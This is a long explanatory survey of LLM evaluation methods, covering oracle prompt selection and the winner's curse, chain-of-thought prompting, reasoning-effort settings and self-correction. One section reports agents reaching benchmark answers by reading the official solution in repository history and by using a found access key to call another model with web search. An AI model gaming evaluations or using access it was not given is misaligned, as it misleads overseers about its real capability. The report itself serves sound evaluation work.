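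Testing more problems or making more attempts cannot remove the effect of a prompt's wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that ordinary error ranges leave this variation out. Wang and colleagues used one wording per strategy, so a real difference between two of their prompts could come from the strategy or just from its wording. Testing several paraphrases of each instruction would help separate the two.

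### Picking the best prompt for each problem

Wang and colleagues base their case for choosing a strategy problem by problem on oracle selection, which picks the most accurate prompt for each problem after the answers have been scored. This selects for lucky runs as well as good prompts.

Suppose three prompts each give a model a 50% chance of solving a problem, and the model makes four independent attempts with each. For one prompt, the probabilities of at most 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 right answers are 1/16, 5/16, 11/16, 15/16 and 1. The best of the three prompts has at most a given number right only if all three do, so we cube these probabilities to get 1/4,096, 125/4,096, 1,331/4,096, 3,375/4,096 and 1. Subtracting each of these from the next gives the chance that the best prompt has exactly 1, 2, 3 or 4 right answers.

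| Right answers out of four | One prompt | Best of three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 29.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 17.6% |
| Expected score | 50.0% | 70.5% |

The expected number of right answers for the winning prompt is

$$\frac{0(1)+1(124)+2(1{,}206)+3(2{,}044)+4(721)}{4{,}096} = \frac{11{,}552}{4{,}096} \approx 2.82$$

out of four, or 70.5%. Oracle selection has added 20.5 points although the choice of prompt makes no difference. On four new attempts, the winning prompt would average 50% again. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, and *The Capability Frontier* (2026) identifies the same bias in earlier estimates of how much one could gain by picking the best model for each question.

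With a fourth equally good prompt, the expected score rises to 74.9%. More attempts per prompt reduce the inflation. The expected score for the best of three prompts is roughly 60% with 16 attempts each and 55% with 64. The inflation also depends on how many problems the model solves only some of the time. If it always solves ten of 30 problems, never solves another ten and solves the rest half the time, picking the best of three prompts for each problem raises the score on the whole test from 50% to 56.8%. Wang and colleagues do not report the results for each problem, so we can't tell how much of their oracle gain is due to this inflation.

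When each prompt gets only one attempt, oracle selection counts a problem as solved if any prompt got it right. This can give a higher score than picking the best prompt for each problem in advance, as Chen (2026) explains in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* If prompt m solves a problem with probability pₘ, the best choice made in advance succeeds with probability max pₘ, while oracle selection counts the problem as solved with probability 1 − ∏(1 − pₘ) if the attempts are independent. With three prompts at 50% each, the best choice succeeds 50% of the time and oracle selection 87.5% of the time, a 37.5-point gap that comes from having three tries.

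A fair comparison between one option and several therefore gives both the same total number of tries. Chen made this comparison for a small group of models in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026). Calling one model three times produced at least one right answer nearly as often as calling three different models once each.

### Four strategies on logic puzzles

Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, tested whether different strategies suit different logic puzzles. TruthQuest has 2,400 puzzles about people who always tell the truth or always lie. ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and with what pet, for example. Each of four prompts described a strategy and its steps:

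- Supposition following assumes that a statement is true and looks for contradictions.
- Chain construction builds a sequence of deductions from the statements.
- The compound strategy combines statements into intermediate conclusions and builds on those.
- Concatenation merges several statements into one that covers all of them.

A fifth prompt named no strategy. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, a puzzle counts as solved if any of the four strategy prompts led to a correct answer.

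| Model and puzzles | No strategy | Supposition following | Chain construction | Compound | Concatenation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, TruthQuest | 47.2 | 45.1 | 49.0 | 47.1 | 47.4 | 82.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, TruthQuest | 63.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 | 90.1 |
| Phi-4, ZebraLogic | 27.3 | 26.6 | 25.1 | 27.0 | 25.2 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ZebraLogic | 32.0 | 31.3 | 32.0 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 36.4 |

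The models did change how they reasoned. Zhang and colleagues read 100 TruthQuest responses per prompt for two of the models and recorded how often the responses followed the strategy.

| Strategy | Phi-4, when asked | Phi-4, unprompted | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, when asked | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 99% | 88% | 81% | 64% |
| Chain construction | 61% | 12% | 53% | 11% |
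| Compound | 81% | 12% | 78% | 34% |
| Concatenation | 55% | 17% | 32% | 2% |

Phi-4 used the compound strategy nearly seven times as often when asked to, yet its accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of its score with no requested strategy. So models ignoring the prompts can't fully explain why accuracy differed so little between prompts on TruthQuest. But the models often didn't use the strategy they were asked to use, especially concatenation.

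Zhang and colleagues see "substantial untapped potential" in the oracle scores, which allow four answers per puzzle. A single prompt's score is the average success rate of one answer, so the right comparison is pass@4 with one prompt, which also allows four.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) defines pass@k over a whole test as the average of 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, where q is the model's chance of solving each problem in one attempt. Suppose Phi-4 could never solve 13% of the TruthQuest puzzles and solved each of the others 54% of the time, whatever the prompt. It would score 0.87 × 0.54, or 47.0%, with one attempt per puzzle and 0.87 × (1 − 0.46⁴), or 83.1%, with four. These scores are close to the actual 47.2% and 82.9%, even though no puzzle in this example suits one strategy better than another.

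The example shows only that repeated attempts could explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues could probably check whether they do, since they sampled the prompt without a strategy four times per puzzle, according to an appendix. They do not report pass@4 for that prompt. If it were about 83% for Phi-4, the four strategies would have added nothing beyond the benefit of four attempts. If it were much lower, say 65%, varying the strategy would have produced right answers that repetition alone did not.

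Multiple-choice tests make oracle selection look even better, because lucky guesses count as correct answers. A random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, but three independent guesses have a 57.8% chance of including the right answer. Lucky guessing could explain part of the gain in *DiffAdapt* (2025), where Qwen3-4B scored between 46.5% and 50.5% on GPQA with each of three strategies, while an oracle that picked among them scored 70.2%.

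An oracle gains much less when a model tends to repeat the same answer. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) reports five attempts per question on GPQA Diamond with Qwen3.6-35B, a more recent model. All five answers were the same letter in 88% of cases, and perfect selection would have added only 3.0 points to the first attempt's score. The oracle gain therefore depends heavily on the model and its sampling settings, so the gain on one model is a poor guide to the gain on another.

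### What usable selectors recovered

An evaluator without the answer key needs another way to choose among the four answers. Zhang and colleagues tried a majority vote, as well as picking the response that the model gave the highest probability or the one in which it was least uncertain from word to word. They also tried a "verifier" method, in which they asked R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after each chunk of about 100 words whether the reasoning was correct so far. Two more methods used the majority vote and broke ties, one by probability and the other with the verifier.

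| Model and puzzles | Best single prompt | Best usable selector | Oracle selection | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, TruthQuest | 49.0 | 57.3 (vote, then probability) | 82.9 | 24% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, TruthQuest | 63.4 | 74.1 (verifier) | 90.1 | 40% |
| Phi-4, ZebraLogic | 27.3 | 28.3 (vote, then verifier) | 37.7 | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B, ZebraLogic | 32.0 | 34.4 (least uncertainty) | 36.4 | 55% |

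A different selector scored highest each time. Choosing the winner after seeing the scores again inflates the result, though the inflation should be small with only six candidates and at least 1,000 puzzles. A bigger concern is that the best selector for one model can fail for another. The verifier raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on TruthQuest by 10.7 points, but with Phi-4's answers it scored 46.9%, below the best single prompt.

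The gains on TruthQuest are too large to be sampling error. But they don't show that using several strategies helps, because the selectors had four answers to choose from and the single prompts had one. Voting over four answers to the same prompt might work as well, but the main results don't include that comparison.

### What would show that problems need different strategies

If different problems need different strategies, the prompt that does best on a problem should tend to do best on it again. An experiment can test this by collecting many attempts per prompt and problem, choosing the best prompt for each problem on half of the attempts, and scoring those choices on the other half. These scores are compared with those of the single prompt that did best on the whole test in the first half of the attempts. If the prompts are equally good on each problem, the apparent gain from choosing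 a prompt for each problem disappears in the second half. But suppose one prompt solves half the problems 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, and another prompt does the reverse. Each averages 50%, but the prompts chosen for each problem will score close to 90% on the second half of the attempts.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, applied this method to five versions of a model that answers questions about images. They trained all five the same way except for the random seed. Each version gave 16 answers to each of 240 geometry problems, and a problem counted as covered if the version's success rate on it was at least 10%. Picking the best version for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single version. When the researchers picked versions using eight of the answers and scored them on the other eight,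 the advantage shrank to 2.0 points.

They also pooled the 80 results for each problem and randomly split them into five groups of 16, as if the versions were interchangeable. These groups still had an average oracle gap of 9.6 points, so chance could account for most of the original 11.3-point gap.

The same shuffle would work for prompts, with one adjustment. A prompt that is worse on every problem, as the direct-solution prompt may be, would make the results look non-random without any problem needing its own strategy. Cakiroglu and colleagues deal with this in a second test, which assumes that

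$$\log\frac{q_{im}}{1-q_{im}} = a_i + b_m$$

Here qᵢₘ is the chance that version m solves problem i, aᵢ reflects how easy the problem is, and bₘ reflects how good the version is overall. Now let m be a prompt instead of a version. If different problems need different strategies, the equation fails, because some prompts help on particular problems by more or less than their overall quality predicts.

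Such a test needs many answers per problem. In simulations with a true oracle gap of about five points, it detected the gap only half the time with 16 answers per problem, and 90% of the time with 64. With four answers per prompt, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, it would probably miss all but large effects. However, the tests did detect real specialisation when Cakiroglu and colleagues trained versions of the model more heavily on different data.

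To be useful, a rule must also pick the strategy from the problem alone and work on problems that were not used to design it. Finding such a rule is harder than showing that the differences exist. Cakiroglu and colleagues built an artificial case in which a visible feature of each problem determined the best version, and an automatic selector recovered 7.9 of the 14.6 points available. When they mixed versions of a larger and a smaller model, the second test found real differences, but none of their selectors gained anything from them.

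## When does telling a model to think, or not to think, still matter?

If a model would otherwise answer immediately, asking it to reason step by step can raise its score by more than ten points. If the model already reasons at length, the same request has added about three points at best and has sometimes lowered the score. Most current models have a reasoning-effort setting, which can change scores far more than an instruction in the prompt.

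### Why written steps help

A language model has a fixed number of layers, and each new token takes one pass through all of them. A model that must answer in its first token has only one pass to work out the answer. If it writes 50 tokens of working first, it gets 50 more passes. It can also use what it has written, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and then it only has to add the two results.

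For a question q, the model could write many different chains of thought c before its answer a. The probability of a particular answer is

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, c)$$

The chance that a model reaches a given answer through a particular chain of reasoning is the chance that it writes that chain multiplied by the chance that it then gives that answer. Written steps raise accuracy if the model usually gets them right and they make the correct answer more likely. They lower accuracy if a wrong step leads to an error that the model would have avoided by answering directly.

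What the steps contain matters too, since the rows of dots that Wei and colleagues tried in place of the working barely helped.

### Gains mainly in maths and logic

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, looked at which tasks benefit from step-by-step prompts. They searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared these prompts with direct ones, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points for symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 for maths and 6.9 for logic. Across these three groups, the average score rose from 45.5% to 56.9%. On all other tasks it rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%, although the step-by-step answers used more computation.

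Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed a similar pattern. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while common-sense and reading questions showed little or no improvement. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or in the model's response. Evaluators can't use this to predict which questions will benefit, since the sign may appear only in the response.

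Some of the other datasets did benefit. Sprague and colleagues ran 182 comparisons on knowledge, common-sense and informal reasoning tasks, and 59 showed a significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons. Of these, 26 were on MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, where the gain again came mainly from maths.

To find out why steps help with calculation, the researchers separated planning from execution. For example, if someone counts 48 people and overstates the true number by 20%, the plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and the execution is to work out that this makes 40. The models first wrote a plan as a short program. Then they gave the answer immediately or worked through the program step by step, or the researchers ran it on a computer. On many datasets, answering immediately after planning gave only a small part of the usual gain. Working through the steps did much better, and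 running the program did best in most cases. So written steps seem to help mainly by helping the model keep track of a calculation.

Sprague and colleagues' paper came out in September 2024, the same month as OpenAI's o1, and its results are for models that would answer immediately if a prompt told them to. They checked that the direct prompts produced an answer early in the response. With a reasoning model, that check would not detect any thinking that the provider hides.

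### Three prompts on GPQA Diamond

A study from the Wharton School, a US business school, included both kinds of model. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, also known as *Prompting Science Report 2*, asked each model all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond 25 times under each of three conditions:

- The direct prompt was "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer."
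- The step-by-step prompt was "Think step by step."
- The default condition added neither sentence and also dropped the instruction on how to format the answer.

The table shows how much higher or lower the average score was with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct prompt.

| Model | Type | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | +13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | +11.7 |
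| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | +4.4 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3 |

Two more ordinary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gained between 4.4 and 11.7 points. Each average comes from 4,950 answers, so the difference between two prompts has a standard error of at most 1.0 point from random variation between attempts. The three-point changes are therefore probably real for these 198 questions but may not hold for other science questions. The researchers found that even GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant, probably because their test also allowed for variation between questions.

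Most models wrote a short chain of thought by default, and asking them to think step by step made little difference. Much of the gap between the direct and step-by-step prompts therefore comes from the direct prompt suppressing reasoning that the models would have written anyway. A strict answer format, like the letter-only one in Inspect Evals, can also suppress this reasoning and could plausibly lower an ordinary model's score by ten points or more.

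Step-by-step reasoning can also make a model less consistent. Besides averaging scores, Meincke and colleagues counted the questions a model answered correctly in all 25 attempts. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 13.1, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 even though its average rose. The measure is very sensitive to rare errors. If a model's chance of answering a question correctly falls from 100% to 98%, its average on that question drops by two points, but its chance of getting all 25 attempts right drops to 0.98²⁵, or about 60%.

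The step-by-step prompt made the ordinary models take 35% to 600% longer than the direct prompt, typically an extra 5 to 15 seconds. The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer, or an extra 10 to 20 seconds. For a user, a three-point gain isn't worth that wait. It may still be worthwhile for an evaluator measuring what a model can do, but they should check each model separately because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower with the step-by-step prompt.

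### Why "answer directly" may not stop the thinking

A reasoning model usually writes its thinking before its reply, and some providers, including OpenAI, don't show users the full thinking. An instruction to answer directly can shorten the reply but leave the thinking unchanged. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide to a model released in November 2026, reports that in Anthropic's tests, an instruction to answer directly without deliberating did not stop the model from thinking at medium effort or above. At high effort and above, the model thinks before almost every reply, even when the user only says hello. Effort barely changes the length of the reply, so a short answer from this model doesn't mean it thought briefly.

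The reasoning models in the Wharton study may likewise have been thinking under both prompts. If so, the three-point differences measure only what asking for steps adds to the thinking the models already do. The extra 10 to 20 seconds could come from more thinking or from a longer visible explanation, so they don't settle the question.

Evaluators can switch off thinking directly in open models. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models with thinking off and with thinking budgets of up to 24,000 tokens. The table gives their AIME 2024 scores in percent.

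| Thinking budget (tokens) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| 2,000 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 4,000 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| 12,000 | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| 20,000 | 73.3 | 60.0 | 46.7 |
| 24,000 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 40.0 |

Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B in their prompt experiment, where the direct-solution prompt lowered its AIME 2024 score by 2.5 points. With thinking switched off, the model scored more than 40 points lower than it did with the larger budgets. The two experiments used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two effects. The direct-solution prompt probably left most of the model's reasoning in place, so its small effect is a poor measure of how much the model depends on reasoning.

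The other results in the table are less certain. The scores are consistent with a single attempt per problem, and the two models that declined between 20,000 and 24,000 tokens each solved two fewer problems. Iacobacci and colleagues describe the budget as a minimum, which they enforced by inserting "Wait" when a model was about to stop early. The low scores at 2,000 tokens suggest that the budget was also a maximum, since otherwise the models could have thought for longer.

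### Reasoning effort in current models

Reasoning-effort levels often run from low through medium, high and extra-high ("xhigh") to maximum, and some models also let users turn reasoning off. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three sizes with roughly five or six settings each. An evaluator who reports only the model's name therefore omits the effort setting, which can matter more than the prompt.

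Results from two 2026 Claude models show how scores typically change. All Things How, a technology site, lists Claude Opus 4.7's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. The Decoder reports how Claude Opus 5 did on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark, in tests by the evaluation company Vals.ai.

| Model and test | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
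|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Humanity's Last Exam | 43.0 | 48.4 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, Vibe Code Bench | 76.7 | 82.0 | 89.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 |

Both models gained more than ten points between low and high effort and very little above that. The declines at the top are only 0.7 and 1.5 points and could be chance. Anthropic describes a similar pattern for Claude Fable 5.2. Raising effort from medium to high improved scores on most of the coding and office-work tests the company tracks, and going beyond high gave uneven gains. Anthropic recommends maximum effort for measuring a model's ceiling, but a model sometimes scores best at a lower setting. In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) corrected the effort level at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from maximum to high.

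Two models set to "high" effort don't necessarily think for the same length of time. Anthropic says that the amount of thinking behind each level differs even between Claude models, and that Claude Fable 5.2 at low effort scored close to Claude Fable 5.1 at higher levels. Evaluators can instead test each model at its highest setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) did this, and placed GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 "at their top effort settings". This avoids penalising a model for a low default, but the models can use very different amounts of computation.

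The effect of effort varies widely between models. Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, had AI agents add 20 features to an existing web application, first at the default effort and then at the highest each model offers. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Model | Default effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32 | 32 |
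| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 28 |
| Grok 4.6 | 15 | 17 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 12 | 17 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 10 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 27 |

GPT-5.6 Luna seemed unable to do the task at its default effort, but it succeeded in more than a quarter of its attempts at maximum effort. This is a clear case of under-elicitation. The smaller changes are less certain. The percentages are consistent with three attempts per feature, or 60 per model, and if that is right, Gemini succeeded only three fewer times. All the runs together cost about $4,100 at the highest effort and $2,250 at the defaults.

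### When more effort doesn't help

*CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, gives stronger evidence that higher effort can lower scores. It compares low and high effort on the same 200 questions, with the same prompts and images. OpenAI's Sol model rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, but Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%, or from 31 right answers to 16. Gemini's drop is a little over two standard errors if we ignore the pairing of the questions, so it could be due to chance, though that isn't very likely. Sol's results also varied by type of problem. It rose from 4 to 10 right answers out of 10 on driven pendulums but fell from 7 to 5 on stress patterns in transparent materials. The researchers suggest that a model with more time may pick up more details from an image, misread some of them, and then reason from the mistakes.

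Extra thinking helps only if the model can use it. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that run scientific experiments, measured this on a group of 38 tasks, using a plan registered before the main runs. The Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemma and Meta's Muse did not, and Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but still scored poorly.

Effort can also change what an agent does. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the overall scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On tasks that required the agent to take the initiative, Kimi wrote 26% more text at high effort but used its tools 54 times per attempt instead of 89, and its success rate dropped from 52% to 27%. An overall score would not show that all six models got worse at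 handling conflict with a teammate at high effort, while their average score for taking the initiative rose by 8.4 points.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, looked at which individual tasks models start or stop solving when their effort level changes. They tested eight models on AIME 2026, GPQA Diamond and two sets of programming and computer tasks. When one model, Inkling, went from low to medium effort on GPQA, the number of questions it solved at least once in four attempts rose by 16. But it failed all four attempts on five questions that it had solved at low effort.

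Such losses can occur by chance, so they don't show that more thinking made those questions harder. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, whatever the effort, and makes four attempts at each effort level. At either level, it has a 59% chance of solving the question at least once and a 41% chance of failing every time. The chance that it solves the question at low effort but not at medium is therefore 0.59 × 0.41, or 24%. GPT-5.6 Sol's decline from 76 to 73 of 89 computer tasks between high and xhigh effort is similarly weak evidence that more thinking hurts. It lost eight tasks and gained five, and a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time by chance. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they repeated one set of tasks four times, the losses were about as frequent as chance would produce.

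The extra cost is easier to establish. On tasks that a model solved at every reasoning level, the most expensive level cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. But turning reasoning off didn't always save money. On the tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and took an average of 21.5 steps instead of 5.4. An agent can replace some of its thinking with extra actions, which a model answering a single question can't do.

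Some tasks are too easy for effort to matter. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran one model 18 times on two small tests at low, medium and high effort, and it got full marks every time. High effort only made it slower. Saxton points out that these results don't show whether effort matters on harder work.

### Higher scores without better problem-solving

More effort can also raise an agent's score by helping it find the answer instead of working it out. In SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark that Sun and colleagues used, the files originally included a history containing the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models scored lower after these changes.

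When Kryukov and colleagues ran DeepSeek 4.1 Flash at maximum effort, it first solved 37% of the programming tasks, which would have put it second. It had found the access key that connected it to its own model and used the key to call another model with web search, which retrieved the application's code. After the researchers blocked this route, the score was 17%. An evaluator who sees a score jump at high effort should therefore read some of the agent's transcripts before treating the gain as evidence of a hidden ability.

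### Do strong models still depend on prompts?

Some evidence suggests that prompts matter less as models improve. In their first report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each GPQA Diamond question 100 times with each of several wordings. Changing "Please" to "I order you to" moved GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 points, but the shifts went in both directions and balanced out over the whole test. Setting the temperature to zero probably exaggerated them, because a slight change of wording can then flip the result when two answers are almost tied. Removing the format instruction, however, lowered the overall scores.

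*GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the relationship with capability more directly, although on an unusual task, generating graphs (networks of points joined by lines) that met certain conditions. Eleven models each received 800 instructions under four kinds of prompt: the instruction alone, the instruction with worked examples, the request "Let's think step by step", and examples that included reasoning. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst prompt on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

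| Group of models | Gap between best and worst prompt |
|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.048 to 0.073 |
| Middle, "stable" models only | 0.018 to 0.019 |
| Strongest | 0.040 to 0.050 |

Across the eleven models, the gap tended to shrink as quality rose, but quality explained only 40% of the variation. One of the two methods for estimating uncertainty could not quite rule out a flat trend. The strongest models were also more than twice as sensitive as the stable models of middling quality.

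The model family may matter more than capability here. Examples with reasoning raised the scores of all three Qwen3.5 models by 0.040 to 0.052, made almost no difference to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and lowered the scores of the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini by about 0.04. Two of the Qwen3.5 models are among the three strongest. The third is in the middle group by quality, but it gained at least 0.040 from one prompt, so it can't be among the "stable" models in the table. The dip in the middle group therefore partly reflects which models the researchers counted. They also left out models specialised in reasoning, which evaluators now test most often.

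The best evidence that prompts matter little for reasoning models comes from the rewording tests described earlier, where scores typically differed by less than two points. But those tests mostly changed wording or format, and the models were already thinking by default. Claude Opus 4.6 solved several fewer problems when asked for multiple strategies, so a strong model can be sensitive to a prompt that changes the task.

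Instructions may matter more in long tasks, where a model has to decide when to stop. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes ends its turn before finishing the task, more often at low and medium effort, and recommends adding an instruction to keep going. Anthropic's guide gives no figures for how much this helps. Its advice suggests that the same prompt could be useful at one effort level and redundant at another. The main effort experiments can't test this, because CaveBench kept its prompts fixed while varying effort, as did Sun and colleagues, and *SciResearch-Eval* tested hints and effort separately.

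## Does asking a model to check its work raise accuracy?

Asking a model to check its work raises its score only if the model corrects more answers than it makes wrong. In experiments without outside feedback, the two numbers have often been nearly equal. Reasoning models also check much of their work without being asked, so a request to check has less room to raise their scores.

An evaluator can ask a model to check its work in three ways. The original prompt can include the request, as the reflection-and-verification prompt does, so that the model checks its work within one response. The evaluator can also wait for an answer and ask for a review in a second turn. Or the evaluator can have the model check its answer against something outside itself, for example by running a program. Most studies use second-turn reviews because they make it easy to compare the answers before and after the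 review.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

A check can turn a wrong answer into a right one, turn a right answer into a wrong one, or leave the score unchanged. Let a be the share of answers that are right before the check, r the chance that the check repairs a wrong answer, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. The check then repairs a share (1 − a)r of all answers and spoils a share ah, so accuracy changes by

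$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Suppose two models check their work equally well, correcting 30% of their wrong answers and changing 5% of their right answers to wrong ones. The table shows the results on 100 questions.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the check | 50 | 95 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 15 | 1.5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Right after the check | 62.5 | 91.75 |

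The weaker model gains 12.5 points and the stronger one loses 3.25, because the stronger model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that checking can make wrong. Checking leaves accuracy unchanged when the model's initial accuracy is a = r/(r + h), where r is the share of wrong answers that checking corrects and h is the share of right answers it makes wrong. Here, that accuracy is 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%.

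Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the same formula and a real case close to break-even. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, first solved 1,220 of the 1,319 GSM8K word problems. When it reviewed its answers, it repaired 27 of the 99 wrong ones (27%) and spoiled 31 of the right ones (2.5%). It was about 11 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, yet its score fell by four problems. (A token limit cut off about half of its first attempts at reasoning, so the model might do better with more room.)

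If r and h stay the same, repeated checks move any starting score towards the break-even point. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this result and tests it over five rounds on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo. Rates measured in a single round predicted the later scores well. In the example above, a second check would bring the weaker model to 70.6% and the stronger one to 89.6%, and further checks would bring both close to 85.7%.

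Stronger models may repair a smaller share of their errors because the errors they still make are harder to find. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that the strongest of three models repaired only 17% of its errors, while the other two repaired 1.6 to 1.7 times that share. But the strongest model made only 30 errors and repaired about five of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

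### The early dispute

Two methods from 2023 made self-correction popular. With Self-Refine, a model writes feedback on its own answer and then revises the answer. With Reflexion, it evaluates its attempt, writes down what went wrong and tries again. Both papers reported large gains on many tasks, though Self-Refine's gains in maths were much smaller.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on an answer key, which the Reflexion experiments had used to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues tested self-review with and without the key on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table gives accuracy in percent.

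| Model and test | First answer | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key | Up to two reviews, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

With the answer key, the model never revises a right answer, so h is zero and the score cannot fall. The key also makes guessing more effective. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried would correct half of its errors within two rounds. For GPT-3.5, that would add 12.1 points, most of the 13.9 points it gained.

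Another part of the reported gains came from weak first prompts, which understated what the model could do without checking its work. Self-Refine reported a rise from 44% to 67% on a task that required writing sentences containing a list of given concepts, but its feedback prompt explained the requirements more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before reviewing its answers and 75.1% afterward.

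A more recent result may have the same problem. In Zhang's study of 29 open models, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after reviewing its answers. It corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 correct ones wrong. But 17.4% is a very low starting point. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues got 40.7% from a much older model by asking it to think step by step. Llama's first answers probably included too little reasoning, and the review may have helped mainly by giving it another chance to reason.

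The wording of the request matters too. Huang and colleagues had Llama-2 review its GSM8K answers once. Its score fell from 62.0% to 58.0% when they asked it to verify the answer and explain, and to 43.5% when they asked it to report any serious problems. Zhang compared five wordings on 11 models, using yes-or-no reading questions, and all five lowered the average score. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while stronger encouragement to switch answers made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

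### Second-turn reviews of newer models

Models trained by reinforcement learning now do much of their checking before they first answer, so a second-turn review adds to checking they have already done. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one round each of Self-Refine and Reflexion on two ordinary models and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, in *Beyond Output Critique*. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems, out of the 60 on AIME 2024 and 2025 combined.

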